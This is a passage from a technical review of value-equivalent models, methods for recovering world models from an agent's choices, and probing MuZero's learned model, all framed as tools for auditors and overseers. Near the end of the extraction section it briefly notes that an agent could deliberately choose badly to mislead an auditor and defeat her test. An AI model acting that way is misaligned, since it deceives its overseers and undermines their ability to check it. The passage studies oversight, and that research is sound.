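where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ according to the model. Every policy in the set must have the same expected total reward in the model as in the world, from every starting state.

Under this definition, the set generally doesn't shrink to the true model even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Every model in the set still allows perfect planning, because it gives each policy its correct value, so the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the world. This guarantee holds even if $\Pi$ contains only the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

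An agent's model can therefore be right about the value of every possible way of behaving and still be wrong about what will happen. Grimm and colleagues prove this for features of the world that don't affect the reward. Suppose part of the state records whether children are in a playground next to a robot's route. If the children affect neither the robot's reward nor its progress, a model that always predicts an empty playground is proper value equivalent. A guardrail added after training to respond to predicted children in the playground would then never trigger during planning.

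Another of their constructions uses a model in which nothing moves. Suppose a robot alternates between two stops, earning a reward of 1 each time it leaves the first and nothing when it leaves the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first stop has a value of about 5.26 and the second about 4.74. In the model, the robot stays where it starts, earning about 0.526 per step at the first stop or 0.474 at the second. Dividing each reward by $1 - \gamma = 0.1$ gives the same two values. The robot has only one policy here, and the model gives it the correct value even though every movement and reward in the model is wrong.

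Grimm and colleagues found less contrived errors in a version of the four-room grid with some randomness. They picked a proper value-equivalent model at random and followed the environment's optimal policy inside it. The path contained many diagonal moves, which the environment doesn't allow. The model still gave every policy its correct value, so the errors had to balance out. An overseer who read this path as a literal forecast would think that the agent could move diagonally.

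### The link to MuZero's training

The game-playing program MuZero is the best-known agent that fits this theory. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, write out the loss that it shares with a related agent called Muesli. Starting from the encoder's latent state, the model predicts the next $K$ latent states, using the actions that the agent actually took. From each latent state the agent predicts a reward, a value and a policy, and training minimises

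$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^r_k + \ell^v_k + \ell^\pi_k\big],$$

where the three terms measure the errors in those predictions. The reward targets come from the environment. The value targets combine several observed rewards with an estimate of what follows, and MuZero's policy targets come from its tree search.

No term in the training loss compares a predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces when the agent gets there. The robot's model could predict one list of numbers for "on the far bank", and the encoder could produce quite a different list on arrival, with no direct penalty. A probe fitted to the encoder's states may therefore misread the predicted ones.

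Grimm and colleagues connect this loss to their definition with a proof about a simplified version, which keeps the value and reward terms and measures both by squared error. If $\ell^\mu$ is that loss and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent followed while collecting data, then for some constant $C$,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^\mu\big] \ge \big\|v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^K_\pi v_\pi\big\|^2.$$

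The right-hand side is zero when the model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$, so lowering the loss lowers an upper bound on the model's error. The proof uses the value error at the start of the rollout to bound the gap between the learned and true values. It uses the value error at step $K$, together with the reward errors, to bound the difference between $K$ steps in the model and $K$ steps in the world.

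The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the search's value estimates equal the network's own and that no state's value error is vastly larger than the average error. In a random environment, the loss can't reach zero because no model can predict every random outcome, so the model may still have some error even at the lowest possible loss.

The bound also covers only one policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. MuZero's search considers actions that its current policy seldom takes, which the proof does not cover. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes a similar weakness over time: training purely on value targets does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy changes. Grimm and colleagues tried a partial remedy by storing some of the agent's past policies with their value functions and training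 the model on those too. This produced a small but significant improvement on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

The ferry example also oversimplifies how MuZero represents a value. MuZero spreads probabilities over a range of bins, and Grimm and colleagues count those bins among the functions on which its model has to agree. At the bridge, the training targets would be 0 on some trips and 10 on others. A prediction split between those two bins fits the targets better than one that puts all its probability on 5. An overseer could then at least see that the crossing is a gamble, though she wouldn't learn what the bad outcome is.

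### Permitted errors and learned errors

The theory describes which wrong models would still let an agent plan correctly, but it doesn't predict that training will produce one. The true model also allows correct planning, and if the network can represent it, it may well be the easiest to learn. For a network that has to estimate the value of thousands of crossings, the simplest way might be to represent bridges. We would have to measure how far MuZero's predictions differ from what actually happens.

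The training loss itself may lead to a wrong model. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) study a family of losses that includes MuZero's. They prove that the usual versions of these losses can favour a wrong model over the true one when the model itself makes random predictions.

In the bridge example, suppose training draws one next state from the world and another, independently, from the model, and penalises the squared difference between their values. With the true model, the two values match half the time and differ by 10 otherwise, so the average penalty is 50. With the ferry model, they always differ by 5, so the penalty is 25. The true model does worse because the loss adds the variance of the model's own predictions. Training therefore pushes the model towards too little randomness, which in this example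 means predicting the ferry.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several states from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. The two models then tie at 25, so the correction removes the preference for the ferry without favoring the accurate model.

Most agents of this kind, including MuZero, avoid the variance problem by using a deterministic model, which predicts a single next latent state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can still give correct values one step ahead in a random environment, but its one predicted state stands in for several possible outcomes, as in the ferry example. In their experiments, models that could represent randomness performed better in some environments.

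The most encouraging evidence for auditors comes from *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which examines when an agent's values determine a unique model of the world. Its first example is a maze with one goal and no randomness. The optimal value of a square is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal, so an auditor can't use the values to tell apart two squares at the same distance. Small random changes to the reward are almost certain to break such ties. An auditor who knows that the world is finite and has no randomness can then identify every transition from the agent's values for a single goal.

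When transitions are random, an auditor may need more than one goal to identify them. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which no single reward function identifies the transitions, even if the auditor knows the values of every policy at every discount. More goals help because each one adds another function whose average the model has to get right. The same idea is relevant to a theorem about agents with many goals.

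In practice, the researchers needed fewer goals than their theory requires. They trained model-free agents and then looked for the transition model that best fitted each agent's values. In the four-room grid, they recovered nearly perfect models from 1 goal when there was no randomness, 4 goals with wind, and 20 goals with random teleporting. For a simulated robot arm, 4 goals for its fingertip position were enough to recover accurate predictions of the arm's movement. Training on values therefore does not always produce a wrong model.

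These environments were small, and the agents had no transition model to check. When several models are consistent with the values, the one the researchers recover also depends on where their fitting procedure starts. An agent like MuZero has a separate transition network, whose predictions could differ from those of the model an auditor recovers from the agent's values.

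## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent with a single goal can plan well using a model that is wrong about everything the goal ignores. To plan well for many different goals, an agent needs a model with far fewer such errors. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea by proving that if an agent is good enough at long tasks, anyone who can give it new goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, so it also works on model-free agents.

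The theorem is a good reply to the worry that a capable agent might not need to know how its world works. Its usefulness to an auditor is less clear, because the agent may not store or use the model she infers from its choices.

### Goals, depth and competence

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward or a discount. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state exactly and doesn't choose at random. These assumptions are standard, but they rule out a bridge that collapses for good, because the agent could never return to a state in which the bridge stands. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible disasters, which an overseer would most like to foresee.

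A basic goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. "Eventually take the bridge road from the fork, then find the bridge raised at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and its depth is then the depth of the longest one.

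Richens and colleagues call an agent competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\delta$ is its *regret*, the largest fraction of the best achievable success rate that it loses on any goal. If the best possible agent completes a task 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must complete it at least 30% of the time. The definition requires no assumptions about how the agent is designed or trained, or whether its preferences are rational.

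The theorem states that such a policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals.

### Finding where the preference switches

Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely the delivery robot is to find the bridge raised when it takes the bridge road from the fork. The true probability is 0.2. While the robot is at the depot, she gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, and its first turn commits it to one of them. It can turn left out of the depot, take the bridge road from the fork ten times, and find the bridge raised on at most $k$ of those trips. Or it can turn right, make the same ten trips, and find the bridge raised on more than $k$ of them.

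The number of raised bridges in ten trips follows a binomial distribution, so the best first turn depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ raised | Chance of more than $k$ raised | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.893 | right |
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.624 | right |
| 2 | 0.678 | 0.322 | left |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.121 | left |

The auditor raises $k$ from 0 and records the robot's first turn each time. A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 2$, and dividing this value by the number of trips gives the estimate $2/10 = 0.2$.

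The auditor gets the exact answer partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.16 and 0.26, and ten trips can't distinguish these. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ might also turn left at $k = 1$, since 0.376 is more than half of 0.624, and the auditor would then estimate 0.1. Ten trips make a goal of depth 21, counting one for the first turn and two for each trip. At that depth the theorem allows an error of up to 0.13 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with $\delta = 0.5$.

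More trips give a better estimate. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on goals with 4,000 trips would reveal the probability to within 0.02. It doesn't have to be competent at every goal of that depth, because the proof uses only one either-or goal for each value of $k$.

Rare events are harder to recover from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that the relative error can be very large for improbable transitions, and that an agent with limited depth or some regret may never have to learn them. Suppose the bridge collapses on one crossing in a thousand and a crew rebuilds it each time. A perfect agent would bet on "no collapses" for any goal with up to 692 crossings, because no collapses would still be more likely than at least one. The auditor would estimate the chance of collapse as exactly 0 until she asked about 693 crossings, a goal of depth 1,387.

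### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better with a *myopic* agent, one whose goals all concern the state right after its first action. To be optimal, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the target. In a world where every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An auditor therefore can't learn anything about those probabilities from the agent's policy, which is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any given transition.

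A deployer can make an agent safer by restricting how far ahead it plans, but the same restriction removes the evidence this method relies on.

### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on randomly generated worlds with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. This version has the agent choose between two runs of outcomes. At the robot's fork, one raised bridge (0.2) is more likely than ten lowered ones in a row ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$), but two raised ones in a row (0.04) are less likely. The robot's preference therefore switches between one and two raised bridges. Using the midpoint, 1.5, and solving $p^{1.5} = (1-p)^{10}$ gives an estimate of 0.21 for $p$, the probability that the bridge is raised.

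The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. For those with 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For those with 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 as depth increased. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked, and the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth that an agent could handle at an average regret of 0.04.

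However, all of these agents were model-based. Each had learned a transition model and used it to choose, although the extraction procedure was given only the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't show whether a model-free agent would have one.

The errors that remained at great depth probably came from the agents' own models. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the error in the recovered models.

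The theorem concerns the true probabilities, and an agent with badly mistaken beliefs wouldn't meet its definition of competence. But Richens and colleagues also give a version for what they call the agent's subjective world model. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound, whether or not the model is accurate. This version is more useful to an auditor because it can reveal the agent's mistakes. However, it assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

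### Many goals and few

The theorem is consistent with the results on value equivalence. A robot using the model that always predicts an empty playground would fail if it had to accept goals such as "pass the playground ten times and find children there more than three times". Each such goal shrinks the set of equivalent models. The goals in the proof cover every transition, so for a competent agent that set contains only models close to the true one.

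An agent's choices reveal far less when it has a single goal. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal deterministic policy for one reward that varies by state contains $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment's transition rule can have as many as $20 \times 5 \times 19 = 1{,}900$ free probabilities.

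Most useful agents fall in between, since they can do many things but not everything. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for these agents. An agent that can carry out a limited set of instructions must have a partial world model, which predicts only the results of actions that serve those instructions. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any block within reach must be able to predict what happens when it closes its gripper on a block, but it may be unable to predict what happens when it closes the gripper on a cable. An overseer would therefore have a guarantee that the arm can predict the results of its ordinary work, but not that it can predict accidents outside its instructions.

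### Hidden states and random choices

The delivery robot can't see the bridge from the depot, so it doesn't meet the assumption that the agent sees the state exactly. Richens and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and several researchers worked on it in 2026.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin for every either-or goal gets at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about its world model.

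The result for hidden states holds even for a robot with no sensors, because the test goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. After its first turn, the robot can drive at random and will eventually make its ten trips, perhaps without ever knowing that it has succeeded. As Cifuentes points out, it only needs to know the one probability that the goal concerns and enough arithmetic to pick the more likely side. The result fails if the auditor states the goals in terms of what the agent observes, and it might also fail if there is a penalty for slowness.

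This also matters for the original theorem, because random driving works just as well when the robot can see. A robot could make every choice the proof relies on by knowing a long list of separate probabilities, without being able to combine them into a plan for a trip across town.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead defines the tests by what the agent will observe. A test might be "If you drive to the river, will you see the bridge up?", and the agent bets yes or no. Fair bets are not enough to recover the agent's predictions, because an agent that gives the event a 60% chance makes the same bet as one that gives it 90%. Nayebi proves that this problem can persist even when the auditor knows the optimal bet for every possible test.

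An auditor can solve this by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. If the agent prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it must put the event's probability between 70% and 80%. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta_K + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta_K$ is the agent's average regret over the choices. For an agent with zero regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. Lotteries should also help with rare events. For example, an auditor could have the agent choose between a one-in-500 lottery and a bet that a bridge will collapse, instead of asking about hundreds of crossings.

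Nayebi also proves that an agent with low enough regret must remember differences that affect which bet it should make. Suppose the robot is at the depot on two days, having seen the bridge up on the first and down on the second. The chance that it will find the bridge up is 90% on the first day and 10% on the second. If its memory is the same on both days, it has to make the same bet, and its regret averages at least 44%. A robot that does better must have stored something different on the two days, though the proof doesn't show where the difference is or what form it takes. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

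An agent in a simulator is easier to question because the auditor can restart it. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav use restarts to put an optimal agent through the same history repeatedly and recover a model of what the agent will observe. The restarts can be inexact, since accepting a situation close to the intended one adds a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials.

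### A model implied by choices and a model inside the agent

A robot that chose its actions only by looking them up in an enormous table, which listed the right action for every goal and every history, would have no transition model and would never predict anything. The extraction procedure would still recover accurate probabilities from its choices, because whoever filled in the table knew them. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

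A real network couldn't store such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that handles them all must compute its answers from something more compact. A transition model is an obvious candidate, and since the network's activity produces the policy, the information must be somewhere in the network. This is a good reason to look for a model inside a very general agent, but a weaker one if the agent has only shown competence at the few goals in the proof.

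The recovered model is easy to read, but only because the auditor defined its states. She has to list them before she can ask about them, so the procedure will never reveal a concept she didn't already have. It would also take far too long in a realistic world. A world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so each action has about $10^{18}$ possible transitions to ask about. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

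The agent must also accept any goal the auditor gives it. A program trained only to win at chess cannot be given a goal about bridges. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can, but it may also have aims of its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour cannot reveal both a model and a goal without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two lead to the same behaviour. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent pursues the goal it receives.

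If the robot dislikes turning right, it will switch to turning left too early, and the auditor will underestimate how often the bridge is up. She can catch this bias by swapping the meanings of the two turns and repeating the test. Swapping won't help if the robot wants her to believe that the bridge is usually down, because it can give the misleading answer with either turn.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) comes closest to a direct criticism of the method. It proves that if an agent is not competent at the test goals in the real world, there is another possible world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An auditor who assumes competence could then recover a model that explains the agent's choices perfectly but is wrong about the real world. The gap in the proof shrinks as the goals get deeper, and Richens and colleagues assume competence, so the two theorems are compatible.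 But the criticism matters in practice because competence is difficult to check. To calculate $\delta$, the auditor needs to know how often the best possible agent would succeed, which depends on the probabilities she is trying to recover. If she can measure those probabilities directly, for example by sending a car down the bridge road a thousand times, she doesn't need to infer them from the robot's choices.

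The method is most useful when the agent knows more about its environment than the auditor does. Richens and colleagues propose using extracted models for safety in such cases, arguing that the models become more accurate as agents become more capable and harder to supervise. That may well be true of honest agents, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that deliberately chooses badly, however capable it is.

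Looking inside the agent would help with some of this, and the two approaches can check each other. Suppose an auditor finds a pattern in the robot's latent state that seems to encode its belief about the bridge. She could alter the pattern to represent a 50% chance of a raised bridge and repeat the ten-trip test. If the robot uses that pattern, its switch should move from $k = 2$ to $k = 5$. If the switch stays at 2, the robot is probably getting the probability from somewhere else.

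Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. Expecting sensible behaviour after an edit assumes that the agent copes with changed circumstances, and Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent which copes with enough such changes must already have a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who want to prove that an agent has a world model at all. An auditor can still learn from the edit whether one particular pattern affects the robot's choices.

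## MuZero: what its learned model gets right and wrong

MuZero's transition model is a separate network, so an auditor knows where to look for its predictions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman strength at the three board games without being given the rules, and that it set new records for average score across 57 Atari games. Other researchers have since trained their own copies, many of them much smaller, to find out what the model predicts and how much the agent depends on it.

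### Three networks and a loss

MuZero's *representation network*, $h$, is its encoder. It turns recent observations (the last eight board positions in Go, the last 32 screens in Atari) into a latent state. The *dynamics network*, $g$, is the transition model. It takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The *prediction network*, $f$, takes any latent state and returns a policy and a value:

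$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The policy $p^k$ is the policy prior. For Go, a latent state has 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, or 92,416 in all.

The loss, which MuZero shares with Muesli, adds up the errors in reward, value and policy, here over rollouts of five steps. The value target is the game's final result in board games, and the next ten rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after that in Atari.

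Schrittwieser and colleagues left out any term for predicting the next observation so that the agent could "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

MuZero's learned model also takes the place of the game's rules during search. AlphaZero's simulator blocks illegal moves throughout the search and stops when the game ends. MuZero gets the legal moves only for the actual current position, so deeper in the search it can place a stone on an occupied point or keep playing after the game is over. In practice, the policy prior soon learns to give illegal moves very little probability because they never occur in the recorded games.

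### How the prior steers the search

Before each move, MuZero runs a number of *simulations*, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts from the present latent state, follows the search tree downwards, and adds one new predicted state at the bottom. At every state on the way, it takes the action with the highest score on this formula:

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

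$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the earlier simulations that took action $a$ from state $s$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $P(s,a)$ is the action's prior probability. With the published constants, $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the last bracket stays between 1.25 and 1.3 in searches of this size. The second term is therefore large for actions with a high prior probability and few simulations. After the simulations, MuZero picks its real action based on how many simulations went through each action.

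Suppose a delivery robot with this search is at the fork, and its prior probability is 0.99 for the bridge road and 0.01 for the park road. The bridge road's average value is 0.5. The search hasn't tried the park road, so its $Q$ counts as 0. After 800 simulations down the bridge road, the park road scores 0.36 and the bridge road 0.55. The search would first try the park road after about 1,600 simulations, twice as many as MuZero runs for a move in Go. If the park road's prior were 0.1, the search would first try it after 31 simulations.

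In the first case, the robot takes the bridge road even if the park road is much better and its model would have predicted that. MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the current position, which makes such omissions less likely for the next move, but not deeper in the tree.

### Two codes for one situation

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues were the first to look directly at MuZero's latent states. They trained small agents on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity, which the agents encoded in four or eight numbers. When the researchers encoded every possible state and plotted the results, they could largely recover the position and velocity, although the loss had no term for either. The encoder had distorted the space so that states the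 car can quickly move between were close together.

They then plotted one successful trip twice, first by encoding every observation and then by encoding only the first and letting the dynamics network predict the later states. The predicted states occupied a completely different region from the encoded ones, even though both lines describe the same trip, and this happened repeatedly in different experiments. A probe fitted to the encoder's output could well misread the predicted states, which an auditor needs to check a plan.

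A possible reason comes from control theory. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, analyse a method very similar to MuZero's for linear systems whose costs are sums of squares. Such costs stay the same if you rotate the latent state. For example, the states $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ both have a cost of 25. If the first number stands for the robot's distance from the kerb, a probe would read 3 in one case and −4 in the other, though the cost prediction is correct in both. They warn that learning the dynamics from one-step predictions may not keep the coordinates consistent, and suggest predicting several steps or aligning the coordinates explicitly.

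De Vries and colleagues tried this kind of alignment by adding a penalty for the distance between each predicted latent state and the encoded one, which brought the two much closer together. Agents trained with the penalty learned MountainCar faster but ended up no better at it. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the penalty gave no clear benefit, though an auditor would probably want it whether or not it helps the agent learn.

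### Turning latent states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a *decoder*, a network that converts a latent state back into the board or screen. For the three Atari games, they also added a loss term that aligns predicted and encoded states. The board-game scores below are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, and the agent without a decoder is fixed at 1,000. The Atari scores are game points.

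| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | clear for short rollouts, blurry after 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | similar, with a few stray stones |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Pacman and ghosts blurred |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | ball blurred |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games, but the differences in the table could easily be chance variation between training runs, so they aren't good evidence that the decoder helps. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the decoder and alignment terms in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. The decoder at least did no obvious harm, so these agents became partly readable with little loss of strength.

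These were small agents, trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move. The decoder learned alongside the agent and helped shape its latent states. Someone given a finished MuZero would have to fit a decoder afterwards, and the results in the table don't measure how well that would work.

In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoder's pictures of the present position, before the model had predicted anything. Yet the agent scored 359 points by hitting that ball, so its latent state must contain at least some information about where the ball is going, and the decoder is probably at fault. The decoder was trained to reproduce the whole screen of 96 by 96 pixels, and the ball fills only a few of them, so leaving it out added very little to the training error. An overseer watching these pictures would see the paddle move for no apparent reason.

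A probe trained only to find the ball might do better. Kim argues more generally that latent states for forecasting and for deciding can't be evaluated by the same probe, because they compress different information. A decoder judged on pixels may drop an object that covers only a few pixels but matters a great deal to the decision, which is a safety problem if the object is a child in the distance.

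Guei and colleagues did not edit a stone in the latent state to see whether the agent changed its move, so even the clear pictures don't show whether the agent uses what the decoder reads.

### How far the predictions hold

Guei and colleagues also used the decoder to compare rollouts with real games. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted positions followed the real game quite well, even when the model had run from the opening without seeing the board again. Individual stones were wrong or blurred, but the overall course was right. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the number the model is run for in training, and then diverged. In all five games, errors tended to be larger for positions from early in training, when the agent played differently, than for recent ones.

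Pictures can be wrong in ways that don't matter to the agent. A fairer test of a value-equivalent model is whether it predicts the right rewards. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u^k_t\Big|,$$

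where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the actions really earn and $u^k_t$ is the reward the model predicts. If four moves really earn 3 points and the model predicts 1, the error is 2, leaving discounting aside.

The error was close to zero over one or two steps. It grew steadily as the sequences got longer, up to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. This happened even when the agent followed its usual policy, which had produced the training data. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy on which it should be most accurate. Value equivalence allows a model to be wrong about details that don't affect value, such as shop signs, but these errors concern the agent's own reward.

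He et al. also tested the model on every possible action sequence of a given length (256 for eight steps of Cart Pole) and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

A model saved at one point in training was also most accurate about the agent's policy at that point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies the agent learned later. The pattern was less visible in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards.

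An overseer often wants to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. She might use MuZero's model to find out why the agent never takes a certain road, but the model is least reliable for actions the agent never takes. A rollout of actions the agent is likely to take is more trustworthy, at least for the first few steps.

### Errors that planning corrects

MuZero plays well despite these errors, and in Go, at least, its model must be very good. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times the search it had used in training, and compared it with AlphaZero, which has a perfect model of the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero across the whole range of search times. If errors in its model had been accumulating harmfully, the longer searches should have exposed them.

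Part of the explanation is that MuZero's search relies on $Q$, an average over many simulations, rather than on the value of any single predicted state. If four predictions are off by 0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, their average is exactly right. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive predicted states gave much smaller errors than using single ones, and the result was similar in Gomoku. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the predicted values were consistently too high or too low, but the error stayed within limits.

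They also argue theoretically that searches of this general type eventually find the best action despite random errors, as long as those errors average out to zero. Guei and colleagues observed this averaging in Go and Gomoku, but it may not hold elsewhere.

Averaging helps the planner much more than it helps an overseer. Averaging 15 values gives the planner a better estimate, but board positions can't be averaged, so the overseer still has to read individual predicted states, with all their errors.

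Guei and colleagues decoded the states in one of MuZero's search trees for Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The legal positions came out correctly, but others were impossible, such as one with a move onto an occupied point. In one branch, Black completed five in a row and play continued until White had five in a row as well. The predicted value still favoured Black, who had already won. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the real end of the game.

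So the planner had the right number for a game that could never take place. The pictures of such states were blurry, which might be a rough warning that a state is unfamiliar to the model. The warning would need testing before anyone relied on it, since a model could also produce a sharp picture of something false.

Planning tolerates more model error in some games than in others. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations and compared each agent's score with its score at 400. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations made the agents stronger. In Pong they made no difference, because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors accumulated. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that Atari scores levelled off at about 100 simulations and later declined slightly.

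De Vries and colleagues also tested the model by "blindfolding" their MountainCar agents. An agent that saw the real state only once every ten steps, and relied on its own predictions in between, still solved the task. One agent trained with the alignment penalty solved it even with 200 steps between observations. That result comes from a single run, but it shows that an agent in a simple world can rely on its predictions for many steps.

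### Whether the model or the prior picks the action

A plan explains an action only if the plan produced it. The simplest test is to switch the search off and select actions using the policy prior alone. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports this test on eight tasks, including video games, simulated bodies, Sokoban and 9x9 Go. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%, agents that used search throughout training but not in the final test reached a median of 90.3%.

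Without search, scores in two environments were far below the median. The score fell to 55.5% in Go, where the agent won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program instead of 72%, and to 32.6% in Acrobot, which requires swinging up a double pendulum. The loss was smaller in Sokoban, where the agents solved 85% of puzzles instead of 97%, and there was no loss in the Atari game Hero.

These scores show that in most of the tasks, the prior did nearly as well on its own as it did with search. They don't show how often search changed a move, since two agents can earn the same score in different ways. Search helped mostly during training, by improving the prior, much as LeCun hopes that his planner will train a policy for automatic actions. An agent trained with only one step of lookahead, and tested without search, reached just 46.7%.

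In the opposite test, He et al. kept the search but removed the prior by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

With the prior restored but the value network still left out, searching with the learned model modestly beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout. The full agent did play Breakout better with search, so that improvement probably came more from the value network than from the model.

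An earlier test by Hamrick and colleagues partly answers the objection that the search failed because random rollouts are a crude replacement for a trained value network. They kept the value network and used a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with both the learned model and the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest value was much worse than following the prior. The likely cause is that the value network was wrong about actions that the agent rarely takes.

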